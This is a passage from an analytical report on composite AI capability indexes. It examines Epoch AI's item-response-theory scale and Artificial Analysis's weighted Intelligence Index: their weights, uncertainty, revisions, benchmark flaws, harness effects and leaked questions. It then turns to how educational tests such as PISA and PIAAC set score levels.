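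Overlap is weakest for new benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the formula can show that a benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think this has probably led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest ones.

Many models also have more than one score on the same benchmark, because different testers used different settings. Ho and colleagues keep the highest. This is reasonable if low scores come from badly set up tests, but it favours models that people test often. Suppose a model's true score is 50 per cent and each test varies by about 3 percentage points. The best of five tests will average about 53.5 per cent, which adds 1.4 points to the model's estimated capability if the benchmark has a discrimination of 0.1. Ho and colleagues reduce a related problem by leaving out systems built for one benchmark, such as the many specialised harnesses for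 SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs.

### Fixing the scale at 130 and 150

Benchmark scores alone can't determine the numbers on the scale, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every discrimination. The paper therefore sets the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an old language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

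Rescaling so that these two anchors score 130 and 150 makes one unit in the paper equal to roughly 24 index points. This is harmless in itself, but the anchors also affect the reported uncertainty. Epoch defines the anchors' scores, so it reports no uncertainty for them, and every other model's interval is for its position relative to them.

Epoch's measurement of GPT-5 may still be imperfect. Suppose new results showed that the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 5 per cent larger than Epoch had estimated. GPT-5 would stay at 150, but a model at 160 would fall to 158.6 even though no one had retested it. The error would grow with distance from the anchors, so it matters more each year as the best models move further above 150.

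### How well the formula fits

The formula explains about 86 per cent of the variation in the scores, and its predictions are typically off by about 10 percentage points. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 0.1, an error of that size corresponds to at least four index points, so a single result is weak evidence of a model's ability. But the models in the dataset have about seven scores each, and if the errors were independent, averaging over seven scores would reduce the uncertainty to about 1.5 points.

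Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, and it fitted about equally well. With the straight line, a rise from 98 to 99 per cent counts as much as a rise from 50 to 51. The seven-point jump in the worked example therefore comes partly from using the S-shaped curve, which the data do not clearly favour. With either curve, a benchmark stops separating models once they reach the top of its scale.

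As an outside check, Ho and colleagues compared the capability scores with time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The capability scores predicted the logarithm of this time well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). The median R² for individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. This result is encouraging, but the test is less demanding than it sounds because newer models are better at nearly everything, so any sensible measure of capability would track the time horizon over several years.

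Ho and colleagues estimate that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, at 1.0 units on their scale against 0.6, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable. They also warn that they have few scores for GPT-3, so the earlier step may have been the larger one.

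The choice of benchmarks had a modest effect on the results. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and repeated the analysis 100 times, the annual gain of the leading models was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units, close to the original 0.55. They also compared benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with those the companies ignore, since developers might train their models to do well on the first group. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large.

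### Uncertainty intervals and revisions

Epoch AI publishes a 90 per cent interval with each score. The table shows some examples from September 2026.

| Model | Released | Score | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | None (anchor) |
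| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 143.8 | 140.5 to 157.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The interval is about 3 points wide for o3 and about 18 for LLaMA-7B, an old, weak model far from both anchors. The interval for Qwen3-Max is oddly lopsided. Its score suggests that it is clearly weaker than GPT-5, but the interval includes scores that would make it clearly stronger.

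Claude Fable 5 scores 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, but their intervals overlap almost completely, so the gap doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 is the better model. The overlap slightly overstates the uncertainty about which is better, because some of the errors in the two scores are shared. If Epoch has overestimated the difficulty of a benchmark used to score both models, both scores will be too high, but the difference between them will be less distorted than either score.

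These intervals probably come from a bootstrap, the method that *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes for the index as it stood that August. A bootstrap redraws the available results at random many times, recalculates the scores each time, and measures how much they vary. If a model has few results, its score can vary a lot depending on which ones are drawn.

Epoch has since replaced the paper's fitting method with a Bayesian one, which generates thousands of sets of numbers that are plausible given the scores, rather than a single best set. Epoch reports the average capability across these sets and the interval that contains the middle 90 per cent. The new method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and assumes that scores vary less near 0 and 100 per cent than in the middle. This should make the intervals more realistic, but they still depend on the formula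 being right.

Scores also change between editions. According to Epoch AI, an earlier edition gave GPT-5 nano, at its high reasoning setting, a score of 138.8. By September 2026, its score was 141.1. The 2.3-point rise equals about two months of progress by the leading models, although the interval for the later score includes the earlier one. New results for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and therefore the score of every model tested on it. The set of benchmarks changes too, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, up from 41.

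A rule or contract that uses the index should therefore specify the edition. Otherwise, a model could meet a threshold of 160 one month and not the next, even though neither the model nor its test results had changed.

### Forecasting and detecting acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale could help predict progress. They fitted a straight line to the scores of the leading models released before September 2024 and extended it by a year. The line slightly underestimated later progress, probably because companies began releasing reasoning models just then. They chose the date for this reason, to make the test hard. A line fitted to data from 2019 onward would have underestimated progress by more.

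All the data since 2023 give an estimated gain of 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67, or roughly 11 to 16 index points a year. Claude Fable 5 came out ten months after GPT-5 and scored 12.5 points higher, a rate of about 15 points a year, which is inside the interval. The forecast has held up so far, but it runs to October 2028 and doesn't account for a new method or a shortage of computing power.

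The paper also proposes using the scale to detect sudden acceleration, such as might happen if AI began to automate AI research. Ho and colleagues simulated ten years of data in which the rate of progress doubled at a known date. With moderate noise, their method detected the change within two to three months. But when they simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one in 38 per cent of cases on average.

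The method produces too many false alarms to be of much use alone. Suppose a real acceleration has a 10 per cent chance of occurring in some period, and the method always detects one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the acceleration is real is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38), or about 23 per cent. The simulations may also overstate the method's accuracy, because every invented model has one underlying capability, as the formula assumes. Ho and colleagues recommend using the alarm only as a reason to investigate further.

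On real data, the method found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in about April 2024, just short of the factor of 2 needed for an alarm. METR's time horizons also suggest a speed-up at about that time, which makes the finding more believable.

### What happens to the error in later calculations

People often use capability scores as an ingredient in other calculations, such as how quickly AI is getting cheaper for a given quality. The result can be badly wrong if they treat the scores as exact. Zhu examined this problem with a scale of his own, which he fitted to 4,605 scores for 782 models. His model is closely related to Epoch's:

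ln(score / (1 − score)) = a(C − D) + error.

He then studied how the price per token (the unit of text that AI companies charge for) changed between January 2025 and July 2026 for models of the same capability. To account for uncertainty in the capability estimates, he drew 20 plausible values for each model, repeated the price calculation with each set, and combined the results. He compared this method with treating every estimate as exact, and with a standard correction that moves the least certain estimates towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month.

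He also repeated the whole analysis without six benchmarks that behaved differently for older and newer models, possibly because their questions had leaked into training data. The table shows his estimates of the annual fall in price, converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Treatment of error | All benchmarks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| 20 plausible values | 40% | 29% |
| Standard correction | 53% | 30% |
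| Capability treated as exact | 59% | 32% |

The same data showed a fall of 40 or 59 per cent, depending on how Zhu treated the error. The 40 per cent figure isn't necessarily better, because Zhu drew the plausible values without using price information, which weakens the link between price and capability and makes the fall look smaller. He doesn't claim to know which treatment is correct.

Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but it nearly halved the estimated price fall when Zhu treated capability as exact. The price calculation depends on the distances between models, and those had changed. Two scales can therefore rank models almost identically and still differ in how far apart they place them. Zhu's scale also ranks models much as Epoch's does, with a correlation of 0.93 across 504 models, but this is not evidence that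 the distances on either scale are correct.

Zhu expected saturation to make his estimates least precise for the best models, but found the opposite. He attributes this to people testing the best models on more benchmarks, which is surely part of the reason. But his formula also assumes that errors are equally large at every score once he has converted the scores to logarithms, so it treats a move from 98 to 99 per cent as just as informative as a move from 50 to 67. A scale with this assumption can't show the loss of precision in the worked example, and his result therefore doesn't prove that saturation is harmless.

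### Splitting a benchmark in two

Ordinary IRT uses the answer to every question, while Ho and colleagues use only the average score on each benchmark. They acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both would make it count about twice as much, without adding any new information. They say they used averages because answers to individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks and they wanted to cover a wide range of tasks. They would like to work with individual questions in future.

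The problem already affects the index. Epoch's current list of benchmarks includes FrontierMath four times, with an older and a corrected version of both its easier and its hardest tiers. Separating the tiers makes sense because they differ greatly in difficulty, but counting the old and corrected versions separately is harder to justify if they share many questions. A model that is unusually good at this kind of mathematics could gain from that strength up to four times.

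Double counting also makes the intervals too narrow. If Epoch entered every benchmark twice, the intervals would shrink by about 30 per cent, because the calculation would treat the copies as independent evidence. Epoch could limit this by giving each related benchmark a smaller weight, so that FrontierMath counts for about as much as a benchmark entered once.

### Whether one number is enough

A single ability score can't show that a model is excellent at programming but mediocre with images. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

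Greg Burnham examined this pattern in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which Epoch published in 2025. He used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which models differ most, then further combinations unrelated to the earlier ones. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, two combinations accounted for most of the variation. One was roughly the general capability that the index measures. He called the other "Claudiness", a profile of strong programming and weak vision and mathematics that is common among Claude models.

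Epoch has responded by publishing separate scores for some fields. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination from the general index, but estimates a model's capability only from benchmarks in that field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. The model does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160, but its other results are weaker. Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks for cybersecurity because the general index contains almost none in that field. A regulator worried about hacking should therefore be wary of relying on the general score.

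These separate scores can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in programming, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index. They can also be based on little data, since Epoch requires only two benchmarks in a field.

A more thorough solution is to estimate several capabilities at once. With two, the formula becomes

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ − b))),

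where a₁ and a₂ show how much the benchmark depends on each capability and b sets its difficulty. Independent analysts have already extended Epoch's model to four. The difficulty is a lack of data. A model with only four scores would have as many unknown capabilities as results, so the estimates would depend heavily on the analyst's other assumptions.

Zhu tried to find out how many dimensions his data contained, but too few models had taken the same benchmarks for him to tell. He also fitted IRT to the questions in each of five benchmarks separately and compared the resulting rankings with his general scale. The median correlation was 0.73. For chess puzzles it was only 0.10, so general capability scores barely predicted which models were good at chess.

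A single number fits well in large part because the data span several years. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything, so any method will find one dominant dimension in such data. A fairer test would use only models released within a few months of each other, where differences in their relative strengths matter more. A single number is probably enough to show that one model is a year ahead of another, but it is much less useful to a company choosing between two current models for a particular job.

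Specialisation can also distort the estimate when scores are missing. If a developer publishes mostly programming results for a model that programs well, those results will raise the formula's estimate of its general capability. Epoch accepts that developers may pick their best results, but says that its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the effect, because Epoch and the leaderboards publish results whether or not they are flattering.

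### An ability that the formula defines

Jo and Wilson raise the deeper objection that the formula in IRT defines the ability, so a different formula gives a different ability. The height of a building, by contrast, is the same whether people measure it with a tape or a laser. Jo and Wilson therefore want evaluators to state and defend the theory behind a score.

One alternative to IRT is a cognitive diagnostic model, which describes each test-taker by a list of skills that they have or lack. For example, the question "3 + 4 − 1" requires both addition and subtraction, and someone who lacks either will usually get it wrong. An AI model might write excellent code but lose track of long documents, and so fail every programming task with a long file. IRT would give it a somewhat lower ability score, while a diagnostic model would identify one missing skill. Both descriptions could fit the same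 results, but the second would be far more useful to a developer trying to fix the problem.

The diagnostic approach also relies on assumptions, because somebody must decide which skills each question requires and whether a test-taker needs all of them or can compensate for one with another. Jo and Wilson don't think any theory is best for every purpose. They add that all these theories treat errors as random, which doesn't fit AI models' sensitivity to wording.

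The best defence of Epoch's score is that it predicts results on many benchmarks fairly well, puts models in a sensible order, and tracks a measure outside the index. Epoch can use the score as a summary without showing that general capability is a real thing inside a model. But this defence only covers the kinds of predictions that someone has tested. It doesn't support a claim that a model scoring 160 can run a business or replace a teacher, since neither the benchmarks nor the checks provide much evidence about such work.

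### What an outsider can reproduce

Epoch's calculation is easy to check because the formula, code and list of benchmarks are public. Epoch AI's *Use this data* offers the scores as free downloads that anyone may reuse with credit. Readers can remove FrontierMath, change the anchors or add a second dimension, and see how the ranking changes. They can't test the OECD panels' judgements in this way, because outsiders can't rerun an expert's judgement with one piece of evidence removed.

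The scores themselves are harder to check. Of those that Zhu took from Epoch's database, 23 per cent came from Epoch's own tests, 34 per cent from independent leaderboards and 26 per cent from the companies that made the models. The other 17 per cent had no clear source. Outsiders also can't repeat every test, because the creators of some benchmarks keep the questions private. They can confirm that Epoch's numbers follow from its table of scores, but they have to trust some of the scores.

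Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its five authors, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah, work there. The index ranks the company's Gemini models along with others. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product over which Epoch has full rights. The formula treats every company's models the same way, so any influence would most likely come through a biased choice of benchmarks. Outsiders can test for this by refitting the index with different benchmarks, which is a better safeguard than Epoch's statement that the index is independent.

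Anthropic appears to have adapted the public code for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, according to *Epoch AI*, an unofficial set of online notes about the institute. Few models have been tested on both the private and the public benchmarks, so Anthropic's internal scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, even though both come from the same formula.

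## Weighted averages, and errors carried in from the benchmarks

Epoch's index can cope with missing results because the formula that Ho and colleagues developed estimates how hard each benchmark is. A simpler kind of composite index needs no such formula. Its makers choose some benchmarks, run every model on all of them, and take a weighted average:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

Each s is a model's score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. The weights add up to 1. This is an ordinary average, so strengths offset weaknesses, as they do in the AGI score.

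### What goes into the Intelligence Index

A prominent example is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and compares their quality, speed and price. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, gives knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each. The table lists its nine tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight (%) | Tasks | Runs |
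|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects that span several imaginary weeks | 15 | 91 | 1 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5 | 657 | 1 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15 | 132 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through typed commands | 10 | 66 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15 | 70 | 3 |
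| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics problems | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions (10) without wrong guesses (5) | 15 | 3,000 | 1 |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |

Most of these tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, the system used in chess, which is based on a competitor's results against others. Artificial Analysis converts it with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000, so a rating of 1,000 counts as 25 per cent. The company chose to divide by 2,000. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make every difference between models on this test count twice as much, even though the official weight would still be 15 per cent.

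For version 4.2, the company estimated a 95 per cent confidence interval of less than ±1 per cent, based on more than ten runs of every test with certain models. That interval covers chance variation when the same model repeats the same tasks, but not the choice of tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, and a model that passes 59 per cent of them could easily have scored six points higher or lower on 66 different tasks of the same kind, which would move the index by 0.6 points. A similar rough calculation for the whole index gives an interval of about ±3 points. Gaps between models are less uncertain, because all the models attempt the same tasks.

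### How weights change the order

Suppose one model scores 80 in coding and 50 in knowledge, and another scores 60 and 66. With equal weights, the first leads by 65 to 63. If knowledge counts for 60 per cent, the second leads by 63.6 to 62. The order changes when the weight on knowledge passes about 56 per cent. If one model were better at both subjects, it would lead whatever the weights.

Something similar happens with real models. Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular fields, weighting each capability by how often it appears in the field's real tasks. In early November 2026, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first in all six fields it compared, so that result hardly depends on the weights. But Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, came second in economics and seventh in medicine. Some ranks mean very little, however. In strategy and operations, the models in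 second to seventh place all scored 58.

The average can also hide a wide range of category scores. Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who keeps an online gallery of model designs, calculates these scores from the company's results. Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 31.7 for general knowledge and 13.0 for science. Different category weights could put its total anywhere from 13.0 to 40.6.

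A test's official weight is a poor guide to its influence, because a test on which all models score alike can't affect their order. For example, Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher on version 4.3 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives estimates of how much each test contributed to that gain, based on Artificial Analysis's published changes for individual tests and the Elo conversion above.

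| Test | Weight in version 4.3 (%) | Astra's gain on the test (points) | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding wrong guesses | 5 | 41 | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15 | 4.5 (about 90 Elo points) | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5 | 9 | 0.5 |
| GDP.pdf | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (work tasks from 44 occupations) | 10 | −2.3 (about −45 Elo points) | −0.2 |

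These seven results account for nearly all of the gain. About a third of it came from a measure with only 5 per cent of the weight, because Astra left questions unanswered much more often than Sol did. For someone who mainly wants a model for coding, the Terminal-Bench result is probably more useful than the total.

The scoring rule within a test matters too. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets partial credit for each objective it completes, but nothing for a task in which it breaks a safety rule. Artificial Analysis put Astra first on this measure with 68.5 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.6 second with 66.7. It also measured the share of tasks that models completed in full, comparing Astra's 41.6 per cent with 32.1 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 28.3 for Claude Opus 5. Grok was almost level with Astra on the first measure but apparently well behind on the second.

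### What happens when the version changes

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index and 53 on version 4.3 because the newer version has harder tests, not because the model got worse. Replacing a test on which a model scores 90 per cent with one on which it scores 33 per cent lowers its index score by 5.7 points if the test has a tenth of the weight. According to The Decoder, an earlier change lowered the top score from 73 on version 3 to 50 on version 4.0, which came out in January 2026.

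A new version can also change how the models rank. Claude Opus 5 had 63 points on version 4.1.1, two more than Astra, but 51 on version 4.3, two fewer than Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 was alone in first place on version 4.2, but tied with Astra on version 4.3 days later, after Artificial Analysis replaced two tests that made up 15 per cent of the weight. Astra had the highest score on both new tests.

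Between August and November 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped five of the nine tests in its index and replaced the other four with newer versions or subsets. Frequent changes keep the index useful for comparing the latest models, which would otherwise have scores bunched near the top. But they make it unsuitable for measuring progress over several years, unless someone runs the old models on the new tests, which takes time. A few days after the launch of version 5.0, Raschka found totals for just 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that have a page on the company's site. He keeps scores from different versions apart for this reason.

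Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which applies item response theory to its own results. The personal newsletter *datamager* tried to get a continuous measure from the same data and proposed rules for maintaining it. Under these rules, an index should always include at least three tests that are too hard for the best models, and its makers should replace any test they expect to saturate within six months.

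The timing of a new version can raise suspicions. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of its index on 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI began to roll out Astra. Artificial Analysis said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but that AI was now improving too quickly to wait. Some users thought it had acted because the old version rated Astra about level with Sol, which didn't match their experience. Whatever the reason in this case, an index will drift towards what its makers already believe if they revise it when a result surprises them and leave it alone when a result looks right. They could avoid this by fixing the dates of new versions in advance.

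### Publishing the alternatives

Statisticians who rank countries by competitiveness or quality of life have faced the same problems for decades. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published in 2008 by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, remains a standard guide. It recommends recalculating an index many times with different but reasonable choices of components, conversions, weights and averaging methods, and publishing how much the ranks vary. It also recommends identifying which choice causes most of the variation, so that people can focus their debate on it.

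For the two models in the coding and knowledge example, an analyst might decide that any weight on knowledge from 40 to 60 per cent is reasonable. The first model scores higher with about 78 per cent of the weights in that range. Reporting this share gives readers much more information than reporting "65 to 63". The choice of range is still a matter of opinion, but readers can see it and object to it.

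Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and the results of individual tests, so outsiders can do this analysis themselves. They can't easily find out what would have happened with tests the company never ran.

### The experts inside the index

An index of this kind relies on expert judgement at nearly every step, even though it has no panel. The staff of Artificial Analysis decide what to include and how much it should count. In January 2026, they gave each of their four categories a weight of 25 per cent. In June they raised the weight for agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own, to 34 per cent. They cut it to 30 per cent in September and returned to four equal weights in October, with partly different categories. These changes reflect the staff's changing views of what matters and which tests are good, and no statistical result required them.

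Other experts write the tests. People from industry built the projects in AA-Briefcase, and scientists wrote and reviewed the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. Maintainers of open-source projects helped build FrontierCode, which tests whether a change is good enough for them to accept. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for judging the answers in GDP.pdf. Unlike the OECD's panel, these experts decide what a good answer looks like before they know which models will be tested, so it is harder for them to favour a particular one.

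The marking also uses raters, mostly AI models. Three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, share the work on AA-Briefcase, which reduces any bias towards models from a judge's own company. For four other tests, which carry 45 per cent of the weight, the only AI judge is an OpenAI model. This probably does little harm when the judge compares a short factual answer with the official one, and Artificial Analysis chose that judge after comparing its verdicts with human ones. For FrontierCode, however, the judge applies more open-ended criteria to code that another OpenAI model may have written, so a panel would be a useful precaution.

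The way tests are marked can visibly change a model's score. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the judges for three tests and updated the tasks and marking of a fourth. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, well outside the margin of error that Artificial Analysis later gave for repeat runs.

### Audits of the benchmarks

Experts make mistakes when they write and check tests, and several audits suggest that these mistakes are common. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The auditors examined the 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. For instance, a test might require a function name that isn't in the problem description.

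The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems the auditors examined, which they chose because errors were most likely there. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of all 500. The 362 problems they didn't examine may also contain errors. OpenAI had already worked with software developers to screen the set before it came out in 2024, which is why its name includes "Verified".

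OpenAI has also estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, are broken. If a model can't pass any of the broken tasks honestly, its score can't go much above 70 per cent, and a reader who doesn't know this might conclude that AI progress in programming has stalled.

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Mathematicians had written the problems to test the best AI systems. Some errors are easier to notice once models can solve the surrounding problems, because a strong model that keeps giving the same "wrong" answer is a reason to check the official one.

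The Intelligence Index has had similar faults. With version 4.2, Artificial Analysis corrected errors in the answer key for a long-document test, and stopped a science coding test from marking programs wrong just because they ran slowly. In November it marked every model's physics answers again after CritPt improved its grading.

### The same model in two harnesses

On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9 per cent in a second harness, which includes features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

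The foundation uses 62.7 per cent to compare Astra with other models, but the higher score is better evidence of what a customer with OpenAI's tools could achieve. If ARC-AGI-3 had a tenth of the weight in an index, the choice between these harnesses would change Astra's index score by 3.7 points.

A company's own harness doesn't always help its models. Astra passed 59 per cent of Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the simple harness that Artificial Analysis uses for its main index, and 56 per cent in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also fell, from 40 to 37 per cent. Both models lost three points, so the gap between them stayed the same. A harness distorts a comparison most when it suits some models better than others.

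Even the way a document reaches the model can affect its score. For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis extracts the text and adds images of the pages if the model can read them. Surge AI, which created the test, sends the original file to each provider's own document reader and uses a different judge. Artificial Analysis therefore warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, even though the questions are the same.

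### Leaked questions and self-reported scores

Models can also do well on a benchmark because its questions or answers were in their training data. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench Verified problems. This makes the flawed tests even more misleading, because a model that has memorized the official solution will pass them, while one that writes its own correct solution may fail.

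Keeping questions or answers private is the usual defence. Tests with private material made up 45 per cent of version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, up from about 20 per cent in version 4.1. But as with the private puzzles in the AGI score, outsiders have to trust the owners to find and publish any faults, as OpenAI and Epoch did. Giving the full set to a few independent auditors would allow some scrutiny and still keep most of the secrecy.

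Developers' own scores are another problem because a company can choose both the harness and which results to publish, and outsiders often can't tell what it chose. Epoch AI notes that people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt or the temperature (which controls how random the output is), so it's hard to explain why two scores for the same model differ.

Artificial Analysis avoids most of this by running the tests itself under the same conditions. Raschka notes, though, that the site's model pages sometimes show an estimate until an independent evaluation is ready, so a reader should check whether a new model's score is estimated or measured.

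### Which errors cancel out

Averaging benchmark scores works like averaging raters' judgements, in that it reduces unrelated errors but not shared ones. If the score on every component of the current index were off by 3 points in a random direction, the index would typically be off by

3 × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²),

which is about 1 point with the current weights. Luck in a single run behaves like this, and so do mistakes in answer keys that happen to help one model on one test and a different model on another.

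Broken tasks, by contrast, nearly always push scores down, so their effects don't cancel. Suppose 16 per cent of the tasks in every test reject all solutions. A model that should score 90 per cent would score 75.6, and one that should score 50 would score 42. Their order would still be right, but the gap between them would shrink from 40 points to about 34. Epoch's formula would treat these benchmarks as harder than they are, which should offset part of the loss for most models. It would still underrate the very best ones, because it assumes that a perfect score is possible.

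The errors that matter most for a ranking are those that favour one developer on many tests at once. If a company has trained its models on leaked questions from tests with 40 per cent of the weight, and this adds 5 points to their score on each of those tests, they gain 2 points on the index, which is the gap between first and third place on version 4.3. A judge that gives higher scores to its own company's style could have a similar effect, as could a harness built around one company's models. Repeating the tests wouldn't reveal these errors, since the advantage would appear every time, but comparing results on public and private tests might.

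### Conclusions that depend on the index

Like Zhu's study of prices, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses a capability index to study something else, in this case whether academic papers test up-to-date AI. It found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate large language models, and measured on Epoch's index how far the tested models were behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

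To check how much their results depended on Epoch's scale, they chose two others, the Intelligence Index and Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena rates models by asking people to vote for the better of two answers. Among the papers covered by either scale, abstracts were still increasingly likely to make claims about AI in general instead of the model that the researchers tested. The odds of such a claim rose by about 23 per cent a year.

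This is a fairly mild check, because the wording of an abstract doesn't depend on any model's score, so switching scales only changed which papers were in the sample. The size of the gap depends more on the choice of scale. Gringras and Salahshoor describe it as about 1.3 times the distance between two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. An index that placed those two further apart would give a smaller multiple. The growth of the gap would be even harder to confirm with the Intelligence Index, unless all the models from 2022 to 2026 had scores on the same version.

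Their broader conclusion, that a typical paper tests something weaker than the best model available, should hold under a different index. The gap can't be negative, because they define the best model as the one with the highest score. It would be zero only if at least half of the papers had tested the top-scoring model, and no sensible index would give the top score to the older and cheaper models in many of these papers.

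The test dates may be a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of index. Most papers don't state when researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated many of the dates. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model on Epoch's index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the main figure.

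## Drawing level boundaries on a statistical scale

Scores on Epoch's index have no meaning in human terms until someone interprets them, so a median gap of 10.45 points doesn't show what newer models can do that older ones can't. Educational testers have long had the same problem with pupils' IRT scores. They either describe what people with a given score can usually do or ask a panel what score someone needs for a particular purpose.

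### How PISA and PIAAC describe their levels

The OECD uses IRT in both PISA and PIAAC to place questions and people on one scale. The PIAAC scale runs from 0 to 500. The OECD puts each PIAAC question at the score where a person has a 67 per cent chance of answering it correctly, and divides the scale into bands. Level 3 in literacy, for example, runs from 276 to 325. Experts then study the questions in each band and write a level descriptor based on what those questions have in common.

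For its AI indicators, the OECD wrote the descriptors first and looked for evidence afterwards, so nobody had checked that the tasks in a descriptor were about equally hard. In PIAAC, by contrast, the descriptor for level 3 summarises questions that thousands of adults have attempted. PIAAC's boundaries are still conventions, though, and moving from a score of 275 to 276 doesn't mark any special change in reading ability.

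The success rate of 67 per cent is a convention too. PISA uses 62 per cent. A pupil at the bottom of one of its mathematics bands has a 62 per cent chance on the easiest questions in the band and about 42 per cent on the hardest. The bands are narrow enough that this pupil should get about half of the band's questions right. The International Adult Literacy Survey, a forerunner of PIAAC in the 1990s, used 80 per cent. Lowering the rate to 67 didn't change how many adults were at each level, but it moved every question down the scale, so the same level now covers harder questions.

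### Panels that choose a cut score

Describing bands doesn't tell a licensing board which nurses are competent to practise. For decisions like this, testers use standard setting, in which a panel of experts chooses the cut score. One common procedure is the Angoff method, named after the psychologist William Angoff:

1. The panel agrees on a description of a borderline test-taker, who is only just good enough to pass.
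2. For each question, every panellist estimates the chance that this person would answer correctly.
3. Each panellist's estimates add up to a pass mark. On a test of three questions, estimates of 90, 60 and 30 per cent give a pass mark of 1.8 out of 3.
4. The panellists discuss their differences, often look at how real test-takers did, and estimate again. The average of their pass marks becomes the cut score.

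The bookmark method relies more heavily on IRT:

1. The organisers sort the questions from easiest to hardest and put them in a booklet in that order.
2. The panel agrees on a description of a borderline test-taker.
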